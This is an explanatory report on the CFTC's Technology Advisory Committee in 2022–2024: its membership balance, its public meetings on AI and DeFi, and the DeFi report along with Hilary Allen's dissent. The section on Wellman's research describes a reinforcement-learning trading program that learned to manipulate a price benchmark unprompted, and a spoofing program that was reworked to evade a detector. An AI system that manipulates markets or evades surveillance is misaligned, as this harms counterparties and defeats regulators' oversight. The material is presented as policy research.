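# The CFTC Technology Advisory Committee under Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero, 2022–2024

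## How the committee was restarted and who sat on it

The Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) was a panel of outside experts that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, created in 1999 to advise it. The committee had not met for almost two years when Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero took it over in September 2022. She recruited new members, who held four public meetings by May 2024, discussed artificial intelligence (AI) at each one and adopted two reports. One report covered AI in financial markets, and the other covered decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning financial services that run as programs on a blockchain and are meant to work without a bank, broker or exchange as intermediary.

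### The regulator and its advisers

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as wheat, oil, an interest rate or bitcoin. The CFTC oversees futures (agreements to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date), options (which give one side the right, but not the duty, to trade) and swaps (in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a changing one). Exchanges, clearing houses and brokers in these markets register with the CFTC and must follow its rules. The agency normally has five commissioners, three from the majority party and two from the minority, who decide by vote.

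The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally covers groups of outsiders who advise a federal agency. It requires a committee's membership to "be fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", a requirement that Schiffrin (2026) quoted in criticizing a later CFTC panel in *Crypto Companies and Prediction Markets are Advising the CFTC*. The agency must also file a charter, which expires after two years unless renewed.

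The CFTC's *Renewal Charter of the Technology Advisory Committee*, filed on 12 September 2022, limited the TAC to advisory duties. Members could hold public meetings, call for reports, adopt them by simple majority and send them to the commissioners, with any dissenting or minority views attached. The charter had no quorum rule. Only the commissioners could decide questions of fact or policy for the CFTC, and the charter did not require them to answer a report.

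Goldsmith Romero was the TAC's sponsor. Each CFTC advisory committee has a sponsor, normally the agency's chairman or another commissioner, who takes charge of the committee and makes sure its advice reaches the agency. The sponsor picks a member to chair the committee and lead its discussions, unless a majority of the commissioners object. A CFTC employee serves as the designated federal officer, who approves every agenda, calls or approves every meeting, attends it and can adjourn it in the public interest. Anthony Biagioli was the TAC's designated federal officer. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Before the Technology Advisory Committee*, Mersinger (2023) thanked him for managing the committee alongside his work in the Division of Enforcement. The CFTC budgeted about $197,610 a year for the committee, including 0.6 of one employee's time. Members received no pay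 or travel money.

### Earlier starts and stops

The committee had gone quiet before, after its charter expired in 2005. The CFTC (2010) announced its return in May 2010, two weeks after a sudden crash in share prices drew attention to high-speed computer trading. Scott O'Malia, the commissioner who had pushed for the revival, complained that the agency was in "a perpetual game of technological catch-up". In a later speech that the CFTC published, he said the committee's 24 members had held seven public meetings in two years. According to a CFTC web page from that period, the members came from exchanges, self-regulators, financial intermediaries and trading firms.

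Under a later sponsor, Brian Quintenz, the committee turned to virtual currencies and distributed ledgers, which are shared databases such as blockchains. Rosen (2018), in *Rescheduled TAC meeting worth waiting for*, reported that the February 2018 meeting was the committee's first in 22 months. AI was one of the meeting's five topics, so the committee's later focus on AI had a precedent. Members approved four subcommittees, on blockchain, virtual currency regulation, automated trading and cybersecurity.

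At the committee's meeting on 14 December 2020, members heard a long presentation on DeFi and adopted a recommendation on how the agency should review sensitive cybersecurity material, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the December 14, 2020 Meeting* (2020). The CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee* web page lists no other meeting until 22 March 2023, 27 months later.

### From renewal to rosters

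The CFTC's *Renewal of the Technology Advisory Committee*, published on 13 September 2022, extended the committee for two years. The committee's purpose was to help the agency understand how new technology affects financial services, derivatives and commodity markets. AI appears in neither the notice nor the charter. The agency added it by name in the next version, the *Renewal Charter of the Technology Advisory Committee* of August 2024. The committee's focus on AI in 2023 was therefore its sponsor's choice within a broad remit.

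The call for members followed on 22 September in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. In *Technology Advisory Committee* (2022), the CFTC asked for nominations and discussion topics by 6 October, two weeks later. It expected to appoint no more than 40 members, for terms of two, three or four years, and could remove them at any time. It also wrote that the TAC "has held at least one meeting per year", which appears to conflict with its own list, where 2021 and 2022 are blank.

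The agency took nominations from the public, as well as suggestions from former advisers, outside contacts, its own staff and people who asked to join. Goldsmith Romero's office played the main role in choosing candidates, and the commissioners then voted on them. In a press release from the CFTC (2022) four days after the notice, she said she hoped the public would help "open the aperture on membership" and that the financial industry's views had "dominated too many discussions in the past".

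The CFTC announced the committee's members on 13 March 2023. CoinDesk's *CFTC Names Executives From Circle, TRM, Fireblocks Among Others* (2023) identified the new chair as Carole House, a former White House official then at the investment firm Terranet Ventures, and the vice chair as Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces payments on blockchains. Goldsmith Romero (2023), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee*, described House as instrumental in writing President Biden's executive order on digital assets. Redbord had worked at the Justice and Treasury departments.

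Nine days later the members met at the CFTC's headquarters in Washington. The agenda had one panel each on DeFi, cybersecurity and AI, and at the end of each panel House called a vote on a subcommittee for that field. All three votes were unanimous, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the March 22, 2023 Meeting* (2023). Members voted to create a Subcommittee on Digital Assets and Blockchain Technology, which merged and widened two older ones; to re-establish the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity; and to create a Subcommittee on Emerging and Evolving Technologies, which would take on AI. The commissioners then approved all three, because under the charter only the CFTC itself can establish a subcommittee.

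The CFTC announced the subcommittee rosters almost four months later, on 14 July, in *Commissioner Goldsmith Romero Announces Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) Subcommittee Co-Chairs and Members* (2023). It named 20 people to digital assets, 10 to cybersecurity and 13 to emerging technologies. House and Dan Awrey, a law professor at Cornell, led the digital assets subcommittee. Tim Gallagher, an investigator who had spent 20 years at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, and Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits led cybersecurity. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Todd Smith of the National Futures Association led emerging technologies.

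### The choices behind the membership

The charter allowed outsiders to join as either representatives or special government employees. Representatives conveyed the interests of an organisation or group. Special government employees served as individual experts, owed the agency independent judgement free of conflicts of interest, and had to file a confidential financial disclosure form. The CFTC could not appoint registered lobbyists as special government employees, but the charter did not bar them from serving as representatives.

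The CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* (2023) lists three law professors, Awrey, Hilary Allen and Jeffery Zhang, as special government employees. Two other members were federal officials, which leaves 26 of the original 31 as representatives. Goldsmith Romero had asked for "diverse, independent, expert perspectives", but most of her members had no legal duty to be independent. Under the charter, a crypto executive who argued for rules that suited her company was doing her job. If the CFTC had insisted that every member be a special government employee, it would probably have lost many of the executives whose knowledge Goldsmith Romero wanted.

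She also kept the group small. Another commissioner, Caroline Pham, took the opposite approach that summer with the Global Markets Advisory Committee, which advises the CFTC on international markets. The CFTC's *Commissioner Pham Announces New Members and Leadership* (2023) reports 128 members across that committee and its three subcommittees, the agency's largest advisory effort ever. A Goldman Sachs executive chaired the committee. Banks, fund managers, exchanges, trading firms, trade associations and crypto companies filled nearly all the new seats, with a few exceptions such as the Milken Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Pham could put a specialist on almost any technical question and hear from most of the large firms in the market, but readers of the committee's advice have to find the outsiders among many industry names.

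The subcommittees differed in the same way. Pham's had many members from outside the main committee. The TAC's charter allowed the CFTC to appoint outsiders to its subcommittees, but Goldsmith Romero used only existing TAC members. She said this would help build "a trusted environment to share expertise" among people with different views, which she thought would produce better and longer-lasting advice.

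The drawback was that 30 people had to fill 43 subcommittee seats. House, Guido and Michael Greenwald of Amazon Web Services sat on all three subcommittees, and seven others sat on two. Kavita Jain, a Federal Reserve official, was the only committee member who sat on none. The arrangement also meant that nearly everyone who would vote on a draft report in the full committee had helped write at least one report, and that any gap in the committee's membership would carry over into the drafting.

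### Sorting the 31 members

One way to judge how far Goldsmith Romero reached beyond the financial industry is to sort the 31 people at the first meeting by employer. Each person counts once, under the main business of the employer listed beside their name in the minutes, regardless of earlier careers. A crypto firm is one that mainly builds, finances, secures or analyses digital assets or blockchains. The National Futures Association is not a government agency, but it goes with government and regulators because the CFTC's own categories place self-regulatory bodies there.

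By this rule, the crypto firms are TRM Labs, Metrika, Lightspark, Trail of Bits, Ava Labs, Espresso Systems, Brale, Fireblocks, Paradigm, Circle and Inca Digital. The exchange companies are CME Group, ICE Futures U.S. and Cboe. The other companies are Terranet Ventures, Klaros Group, Kroll, Amazon Web Services, S&P Global Commodity Insights, IBM and Themis Trading. American University, Cornell and Michigan each had a law professor on the committee. The public interest groups are Better Markets (which campaigns for tighter financial regulation), the Environmental Defense Fund, the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy and Brookings. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the National Futures Association form another group.

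| Employer | Full committee, March 2023 | Digital assets | Cybersecurity | Emerging technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto firms | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Exchanges | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other finance and technology firms | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Academia | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Public interest groups and think tanks | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Government and regulators | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **31** | **20** | **10** | **13** |

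Companies held 21 of the 31 seats, or 68%. Without IBM, Amazon Web Services and Kroll, which are arguably not financial firms, the count is 18, or 58%. Between 10 and 14 members belonged to the crypto industry, depending on how four members are classified. The member from Trail of Bits could be excluded because the firm also checks ordinary software. Three others could be included because CoinDesk's account listed House's firm among the crypto names, John Palmer ran Cboe's digital asset business, and Greenwald led on digital assets at Amazon.

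The minutes of the December 2020 meeting give a rough baseline, since they show who attended and not the full membership. Of the 15 members present, 11 came from companies or law firms (73%), two from self-regulatory bodies and two from law schools. The share from business had hardly changed by 2023, but the kind of business had. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and BlackRock sent people in 2020. In March 2023 no bank, conventional fund manager, futures broker or commodity producer attended as a member, which is odd for a committee that advised the derivatives regulator. Crypto firms had taken their place. The number of public interest groups rose from none to four, the clearest way in which Goldsmith Romero kept her promise.

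The balance also varied between subcommittees. All eleven people from crypto firms sat on the digital assets subcommittee, which had 20 seats. A subcommittee could adopt its report by simple majority, so they could adopt one without anyone else's vote, though the full committee still had to adopt it. Better Markets had the only public interest seat on that subcommittee. The emerging technologies subcommittee was the most evenly mixed of the three, with seven members from companies and six from elsewhere, including all four public interest members.

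### The shortage of AI specialists

Very few of the 31 members worked mainly on AI. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist, led IBM's work on AI ethics. Turner Lee studied technology policy, including bias in AI systems, but did not build such systems. Smith, who ran data science at the National Futures Association, might count under a looser definition. Rossi and Turner Lee joined the emerging technologies subcommittee, whose other eleven members were mostly known for their work in payments, cybersecurity, trading, law or public policy.

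Timing may explain part of this. Nominations closed eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the CFTC had asked for expertise in financial technology generally. Crypto was more pressing for the agency at the time. But the commissioners did not approve the list until the following March, when AI was already on the agenda, and they could have appointed up to nine more people under the cap of 40.

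The gap narrowed later. Michael Wellman, a University of Michigan computer scientist who studies AI and trading, appears as an invited speaker in the CFTC's *Minutes of the January 8, 2024 Meeting* (2024) and as a member in its *Minutes of the May 2, 2024, Meeting* (2024). He also joined the emerging technologies subcommittee, as did Todd Conklin, by then the Treasury's chief AI officer. A later CFTC membership list has 14 names on the subcommittee, since Michael Panfil of the Environmental Defense Fund had left. Jain had also left, and the full committee had 30 members. Wellman joined the subcommittee late in its work, since the vote on its AI report took place at the May meeting.

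### Praise and criticism

Early press comment focused more on crypto than on AI. In *CFTC appoints crypto execs to its Technology Advisory Committee*, Finneseth (2023) wrote that the appointments signalled "a more open stance" towards the industry, and thought many in crypto would welcome the contrast with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Emin Gün Sirer, the head of Ava Labs and a new member, promised on Twitter to "bring the benefits of blockchains to our financial system". In a TRM Labs (2023) announcement, Redbord, also a new member, named regulatory standards for crypto, a more open financial system and the fight against illicit activity as his company's main concerns.

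Goldsmith Romero defended the list for its expertise and breadth. She said in the same announcement that she had "reimagined TAC membership" to bring together people from the technology industry, federal government, universities and public interest groups. At the first meeting, she added that many of them had never worked with the CFTC before. The sorted list shows that variety, but it is weaker evidence that she had reduced the influence of companies with a stake in the CFTC's decisions, since it includes Circle, Paradigm, Ava Labs and the exchanges.

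The CFTC renamed the TAC the Innovation Advisory Committee in January 2026. Schiffrin, who works for Better Markets, argued that the new committee's membership broke the balance requirement. Of its 35 members, he counted 16 from crypto and DeFi, two professors and no public interest group. By his count, crypto firms held 46% of the seats, compared with about 35% on the TAC by the count above. The TAC also had three professors and four public interest members, one of them from Better Markets.

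## What the public meetings heard about artificial intelligence

The four meetings included twelve talks on AI. Federal officials gave six and committee members gave five, counting Todd Conklin of the Treasury in both groups. The early talks dealt mainly with AI's effects on the public. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, examined trading most closely. In January 2024, he described how a program could learn to manipulate a market without anyone telling it to.

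### March 2023: rights, ethics and attacks

Goldsmith Romero opened the first meeting with a definition of responsible AI, the committee's term for AI that is fair, robust, transparent, explainable and protective of privacy. She said that people should be able to understand and audit the logic behind AI-driven investment strategies, and that the training data should be "diverse, unbiased, and representative". She then said that ChatGPT had written the explanation word for word and that it seemed "pretty spot on" to her (transcript, CFTC, *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2023).

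Alan Mislove, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles from October 2022. It lists five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and the choice of a human alternative. It applies to any automated system that could seriously affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Mislove's office set the scope this way because the technology changes too fast to define. His example of an unsafe system was a hospital program for predicting sepsis, which raised so many false alarms that staff grew tired of them. He also suggested that companies in sensitive fields such as personal finance might have to give up some confidentiality, including trade secrets, so that others could check their systems.

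The Blueprint was an awkward fit for a derivatives regulator. Its test clearly covers a person whose bank refuses a loan, but it is harder to apply to a distorted futures price, because the harm spreads across other traders and the businesses that rely on the price.

Francesca Rossi of IBM tied each ethical problem to the way AI works. Machine learning programs find patterns in examples instead of following steps that a programmer wrote. They therefore need a lot of data, which raises privacy problems, and they can pick up discriminatory patterns from it. They work by probability, so some of their output will be wrong and someone has to answer for the errors. She also distinguished explainability from transparency, which people often confuse with it. Explainability is a property of the technology, such as a lending program's ability to give the reason for a refusal, while transparency depends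 on the people who build the technology, who should tell users enough to use it well.

Rossi's main evidence was IBM's own experience. The company began in 2017 with three high-level principles, which she said were not useful to its developers. It then produced software tools for measuring fairness and explainability, but found that these were not enough on their own. Rossi put more weight on IBM's internal ethics board, which could stop a deal and was "not just an advisory board". IBM organized its work under explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy, the same five headings that the committee's own AI report used a year later. This was a company's account of its own arrangements, and she gave no figures for how often the board had blocked anything.

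Tim Gallagher, the former FBI investigator, warned of criminals using AI for malware, phishing and pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up a price and then sell. AI could help these fraudsters recruit investors, invent online profiles and write fake news. Members asked how a firm could protect itself if someone coerced it into manipulating markets with its own AI, and how anyone could evaluate a generative system with no specific purpose. The CFTC's minutes list these topics but not the speakers' answers.

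### July 2023: audits, bias and cybersecurity

By July the discussion had moved from principles to how to check AI systems. Travis Hall spoke about a request for public comment on holding AI developers accountable, issued by his agency, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The request drew 1,400 responses, according to *CFTC committee discusses technology and cyber issues*, a report from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. Hall said that respondents broadly opposed a single set of rules for all AI and preferred to consider each use and its risks. They disagreed about compulsory audits. Auditors would need access to trade secrets and other sensitive data, and would have to examine a system throughout its life. Hall thought financial audits and privacy assessments could serve as references, though not as exact models. He had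 no final findings because the NTIA did not publish its final report until March 2024.

Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings argued that bias can enter an AI system at any stage, including after release. Some groups appear too often in public data and others too rarely, and some scholars call the result "traumatized data". She wanted people from varied backgrounds to help build systems and interpret their results, because who does this work also matters. She left open whether regulation, voluntary commitments or industry standards would work best. Members asked whether the country needed a new agency for AI and how to tell if a model had enough data to be reliable.

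Dan Guido of Trail of Bits said AI could already help turn compiled programs back into readable code, find security flaws in browsers and write convincing phishing emails. He said it would speed up mid-level engineers on broad tasks where mistakes were acceptable, but could not replace people in work that required mastery or perfection.

Guido also told the committee that nobody could regulate or restrict AI well enough to prevent bad outcomes. He preferred to measure its abilities systematically and build better defences. He expected some existing defences to become obsolete, including phishing training and software that recognises known attacks by their signatures.

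DeFi and cybersecurity took up much of the first three meetings. In March, Conklin drew lessons from the ransomware attack on ION Markets, a software supplier, which had disrupted derivatives trading and clearing around the world early that year. In July, Anthony Biagioli explained three court rulings in the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who ran a crypto trading platform by online vote. The court held that such a group can be sued as an association, that the CFTC could deliver legal papers to it through a website help chat and an online forum, and that it counts as a "person" under the law the CFTC enforces. An official from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, then discussed how banks should choose, monitor and leave outside suppliers. Commissioner Kristin Johnson returned to the ION attack in January 2024 and pointed out that the CFTC's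 proposed rule on cyber resilience left out clearing houses.

### January 2024: the executive order

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser at the White House, presented the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the previous October. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing models and labelling AI-generated content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

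The order had limited reach over the CFTC, an independent agency, even while it was in force. Turner Lee asked what was left for Congress to do, and Kelly replied that the order left a good deal both to Congress and to independent agencies, which the president would not direct. Corey Then of Circle asked whether the White House had considered a separate regulator for AI, and Kelly said that was a question for Congress. Goldsmith Romero asked who owns the data that AI systems need and who may charge for it. Kelly discussed privacy law and a pilot programme to give researchers data and computing power, but did not say who owns the data.

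Her examples from finance included biased lending and criminals who clone a customer's voice to get into an account. She also mentioned a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, which made share prices fluctuate in May 2023 before officials debunked it.

### How a trading program could learn to manipulate

Wellman's group had studied automated trading for about 15 years. In the January transcript, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), he noted that many rules on manipulation depend on what the trader intended. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts, usually to mislead others about supply or demand. Intent is hard to prove even against a person, and if a program makes the decisions, there may be no human intent to find. Wellman called this an AI loophole and said regulators should look for others like it.

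His group built a simulated market to test whether a program would manipulate a benchmark without being told to. They chose the volume-weighted average price, in which larger trades count for more. Parties to a contract can use such a benchmark to determine how much one owes the other. In earlier theoretical work, Duffie and Dworczak had found it the hardest to manipulate of the benchmarks they studied.

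The group then added a trader that held contracts tied to the benchmark, so it could earn money in two ways:

*total profit = profit from trading + profit from the benchmark contracts*

The trader used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually favours the actions that score well. Its score was the total profit. The researchers never told it to move the benchmark.

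The program learned to do so anyway. With both learning methods the group tried, it earned less from trading than a trader without contracts, but more in total. It took losses in the market because moving the benchmark made its contracts more valuable. The gains were fairly small when the simulation included a market maker, a trader who steadies the price by constantly offering to buy and sell. Without one, the program made what Wellman called "crazy amounts of additional profit".

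The other traders in the simulated market also did slightly better, because they picked up some of the money the manipulator gave away. Wellman concluded that they would not police the manipulation. The people on the other side of the benchmark contracts lost money, but the simulation left them out.

This is good evidence that a program can arrive at manipulation simply by seeking profit, though it doesn't show that any firm's program has done so in a real market. The legal gap may be narrower than the talk implied, because the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbids reckless as well as intentional use of a deceptive scheme, so a firm that ignored obvious warning signs could still be liable. And in Wellman's experiment, a person had decided to include the contracts in the score.

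A regulator might respond by training a program to detect manipulation, but Wellman said a manipulator can use each better detector to practise evasion. His group tried this with a simple spoofing program and a detector that easily told it apart from an honest market maker. They changed the spoofer to place more orders on both sides of the market, as a market maker does, then built a new detector, and repeated the cycle several times. The spoofer evaded detection, but its disguise weakened the manipulation. Wellman was little reassured, because his team might have missed a cleverer disguise. He wanted regulators to use AI for surveillance as much as they could, but also to rely on other tools, such as watermarks that show when a bot is responsible for an action.

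Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading asked whether AI had already made the Consolidated Audit Trail obsolete. The trail is a huge database of stock market orders that took ten years to set up. Wellman answered that regulators would be worse off without it, because a single exchange sees only its own trades and manipulation often crosses several exchanges. Turner Lee asked whether firms should disclose more about their use of AI. Wellman said "absolutely, yes", and expected firms to object that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

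Wellman and Goldsmith Romero both brought up the Financial AI Risk Reduction Act, a bill that Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy had recently introduced. Wellman said it would explicitly close the loophole. Goldsmith Romero said it would change the powers of the Securities and Exchange Commission to ensure accountability, address intent and allow triple damages. She said the CFTC "might need comparable authority" and urged the emerging technologies subcommittee to take up the issue. Without a similar change to the CFTC's powers, the loophole would have stayed open in futures markets. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

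### AI Day, May 2024

The committee devoted its entire 2 May 2024 meeting to AI. Most of the outside speakers talked about how organisations should adopt and control it, and said less about markets than Wellman had.

Sunayna Tuteja, the Federal Reserve's chief innovation officer, said her colleagues could try generative AI in Launchpad, a testing system closed off from the Fed's working systems. Some of the uses staff proposed turned out not to need generative AI. The Fed was still experimenting, and she thought the technology might become a copilot but was "nowhere near" ready to fly the plane by itself.

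Kirsten Wegner led the Modern Markets Initiative, an advocacy group for automated trading firms, but said she was speaking for herself. She credited automation with making trading cheaper and more efficient. She said people should keep control of AI, and that policymakers needed clearer definitions and a federal privacy law. She also said many firms would buy AI systems from outside suppliers instead of building them, and would need to know who was liable when something went wrong.

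Elham Tabassi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, explained its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from early 2023. An organisation first works out where it uses AI and what could go wrong ("map"), then assesses those risks ("measure") and acts on them ("manage"). A fourth function, "govern", covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three. In January, Goldsmith Romero had asked the subcommittee to consider whether the CFTC should impose standards like these on the firms it regulates.

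Conklin presented the broadest evidence on how financial firms were using AI, drawn from 42 interviews the Treasury had conducted for a report on AI and cybersecurity. The Treasury found that firms were cautious about generative AI, and that small firms struggled because they had too little data to develop their own systems. Members worried that AI would widen the gap between large and small institutions, and asked about fraud. The interviews covered finance in general, so they did not establish how futures brokers or commodity traders used AI.

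### What the format could produce

The committee relied on invited talks, which gave the commissioners quick access in public to White House officials, standards experts and a leading researcher. The agency also published transcripts, which readers need to check the shorter minutes. For example, according to the CFTC's minutes for January 2024, Wellman thought weak regulatory infrastructure made finance susceptible to AI. In the transcript, however, he called finance's regulatory infrastructure more "established, sophisticated, well-oiled" than its equivalents elsewhere, and suggested that finance could lead other fields.

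Members had little time to discuss the AI talks. For the first AI session, in July 2023, the CFTC's *Release Number 8753-23* (2023) allotted 25 minutes to two talks and 20 minutes to discussion, and 25 members attended. In January 2024, the two AI talks fill roughly twice as many transcript pages as the questions that followed. Some good questions got thin answers. When Carole House asked how regulators should examine financial firms that adopt AI, Tuteja answered with an anecdote about America Online sending out floppy disks in the 1990s, according to the transcript of AI Day, the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024).

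The committee also collected no new data. It did not survey the firms the CFTC regulates, and no bank, broker, exchange or trading firm gave a talk about its own AI systems. Speakers could therefore show that a risk was plausible, as Wellman did, but not how common it was in the CFTC's markets.

### Where the commissioners stood

Commissioner Goldsmith Romero thought regulators could start considering guardrails before they fully understood generative AI. She wanted the people who design and deploy AI to be accountable for it, with governance requirements to stop firms from "blindly deploying" a tool that causes harm. Commissioner Johnson also called for guardrails, and for enforcement powers that could keep up with AI-driven trading. She worried that generative AI would amplify the bias in its underlying data.

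In a recorded statement for AI Day, Summer Mersinger said that "intervention before investigation is a dangerous recipe for regulatory overreach." She argued that rules should address outcomes, whatever the technology, because rules about a particular technology soon fall behind it. She wanted the CFTC to investigate first, apply what it learned to its existing law, and then decide whether the evidence supported new rules or other changes.

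Caroline Pham thought that much of what was needed to govern AI already existed. Financial firms had used forms of AI for years under regulators' supervision, and had ways to manage the risks of technology, cyberattacks and outside suppliers. She considered the key to be model risk management, which means testing a model, documenting its limits and having someone independent review it. For trading, she suggested starting from the existing controls on algorithms.

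Jonah Crane of Klaros Group, a committee member, had asked Wellman in January whether a firm that followed NIST's framework would have done enough, given that financial regulators mostly said their existing rules covered AI while other parts of government were writing new standards for it. Wellman could not say, and expected regulators to make mistakes both by acting and by failing to act.

His own experiment shows how the commissioners' approaches differ. Under Pham's approach, an independent reviewer might notice that a program kept losing money in the market while its benchmark contracts gained, and the firm could stop the program. If nobody noticed, the CFTC would still have to determine who was responsible and whether they had broken the law, which is the problem Goldsmith Romero wanted the subcommittee to examine. Mersinger's test would require evidence that the existing rules fell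 short, and a simulation could supply only part of that evidence.

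## How two reports were written, disputed and adopted

The committee's formal advice began as reports drafted by its subcommittees. A subcommittee presented its report at a public meeting, where the other members could question it. Carole House, the chair, then asked for a motion and a second, and a CFTC employee called the roll. A report passed by simple majority, and abstentions did not count as votes. Since the charter set no quorum, a report could in principle pass with a few yes votes if everyone else abstained. The commissioners received the report along with any dissent, and they were not required to act on either.

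The committee used this procedure twice, for a report on DeFi on 8 January 2024 and for one on AI on 2 May. No member voted against either report. But Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University who missed the January vote, rejected the DeFi report's recommendations in writing.

### What the DeFi report was for

The DeFi report, the CFTC's *Decentralized Finance*, is 79 pages long, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *CFTC Advisory Subcommittee Releases Report on DeFi* (2024). In the report, the digital assets subcommittee set out to give policymakers and the industry a framework for approaching regulation. It hoped to inform Congress, state legislatures and international standard setters as well as the CFTC. In *Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024), Goldsmith Romero argued that without such study the country could face "harmful unintended consequences".

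The subcommittee worried most that nobody is clearly responsible when a DeFi system goes wrong. A customer of an ordinary futures broker can complain to the broker, and the CFTC can take the broker to court. In DeFi, a program may carry out the trades while scattered developers and token holders share control over it. Customers who lose money may have nobody to complain to, and a regulator may find nobody able to change the program in a crisis. The subcommittee added that some projects had been designed to avoid clear responsibility.

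It defined DeFi in two ways. One definition describes what many DeFi entrepreneurs hope to build: a highly automated financial network with no single point of failure, no single source of information and no central authority able to alter or censor that information. Few existing systems fit. The subcommittee therefore also described decentralization as a matter of degree, along five dimensions:

- access, or how freely people can take part;
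- development, or how many independent programmers build and maintain the software;
- governance, or who makes the decisions that the software does not, including whether to override it in an emergency;
- balance sheets, or whether customers keep direct ownership of their assets instead of handing them to an intermediary;
- operations, or how far a project relies on outside parties for work such as processing transactions.

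A platform can score high on one dimension and low on another. For example, anyone might be able to trade on it while a few core developers control the code.

Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading asked at the January meeting whether the drafters had fought over any word. He had once served on a CFTC subcommittee that tried to define high-frequency trading. The other members' businesses depended on the definition, and he had publicly dissented over the wording. Dan Awrey, who led the DeFi work with House, said the argument had been about approach. A single definition would tell firms whether a rule applied to them, but it would force very different systems into one legal category. House said many in the industry had asked for a fixed level of decentralization at which a project would be unregulated. The subcommittee decided no such threshold would work because the systems differ too much.

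That decision matters for judging the subcommittee's independence. People from crypto firms held 11 of its 20 seats when the CFTC announced the roster. Some of their companies might have gained from a clear exemption, but they did not get one.

### What it recommended

Under the recommendations, policymakers should first find out what they do not know about DeFi and collect the missing data, then determine which existing rules apply. Next they should identify and rank the risks, compare possible responses such as disclosure rules or outside audits, and ask for new legal powers where the existing ones are insufficient. Throughout, they should cooperate with other regulators, standard setters and the people who build DeFi systems.

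The subcommittee applied this sequence to one urgent problem, criminals' use of DeFi. It called for quick work on digital identity and anti-money-laundering checks. The hard part would be deciding what user information should be discoverable, by whom and under what conditions.

Most of this advice was for "policymakers" in general. Awrey explained that DeFi raised nearly every kind of financial risk and that no single agency was responsible for all of them. His point was reasonable, but it also meant that the CFTC could do little and say that much of the work belonged to other agencies. The subcommittee had not estimated how likely or how serious each risk was. Awrey acknowledged that it lacked the "firepower" to survey every DeFi project.

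Committee member Steve Suppan of the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy asked whether DeFi platforms would have to follow the CFTC's core principles, the basic requirements for exchanges and clearing houses. If not, he said, established firms would be at a disadvantage, and he had found nothing in the report about competition between the two. Awrey agreed that the question was important and said it belonged in the proposed survey of existing rules. Suppan also worried that most DeFi applications ran on one blockchain, so a failure there could affect them all. Awrey replied that such concentration would defeat the purpose of DeFi, which is supposed to spread risk.

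Sunil Cutinho, the chief information officer of the exchange company CME Group, had helped draft the report but had reservations about the technology. He said a decentralized system does not hold up well when financial exposures last for a day or longer, as they do in many derivatives. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits was concerned about software faults. Ordinary developers can fix faults after releasing a program, but a fault in DeFi can be as final as one in a rocket, so he thought DeFi oversight should look more like NASA's than like conventional financial regulation.

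### Allen's dissent

Allen was travelling, so Awrey read her statement aloud just before the vote. Allen praised the technical descriptions and thought the account of the risks was perhaps the best she had seen. She also welcomed the decision not to specify how much decentralization is enough. She wrote that any such threshold would reflect current technology and give firms new ways around the rules.

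Allen objected that much of what DeFi's supporters promised was impossible, often because of economic incentives. She thought DeFi might work if it became very similar to existing finance, but then its extra complexity would be pointless and its new risks would remain. Regulators would therefore be spending scarce resources on something unlikely to deliver new benefits. She said the subcommittee had not considered what other work regulators would have to give up, and added that venture capital was already moving from DeFi to AI.

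Allen particularly opposed special treatment for DeFi, such as waivers or sandboxes, in which a regulator lets firms test products under relaxed rules. The subcommittee had listed "risk-based regulatory relief" as one way to support research and asked policymakers to consider how much relief a sandbox should offer. Allen said these would in effect roll back protections for the public.

House replied that DeFi would continue to develop with or without the government and that it involved sensitive, high-risk activities. Goldsmith Romero had said earlier that DeFi systems held more than $50 billion. House considered that amount substantial and thought policymakers had a duty to set guardrails.

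This answers a claim Allen had not made, that regulators could safely ignore DeFi. She accepted the risks but questioned how much to spend on them, and House did not say what the recommended work would cost or what it would displace. An agency can enforce its existing rules without designing new ones for DeFi, as the CFTC did against Ooki DAO. House had made a better argument in her earlier presentation, that a regulator has to find out who controls a system and whether the law covers them before it can enforce anything. That argument supports some of the proposed research but gives little support to waivers and sandboxes.

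Saluzzi said he wished he had heard the statement earlier, because it was making him think. A few minutes later he abstained.

### How the subcommittee wrote the AI report

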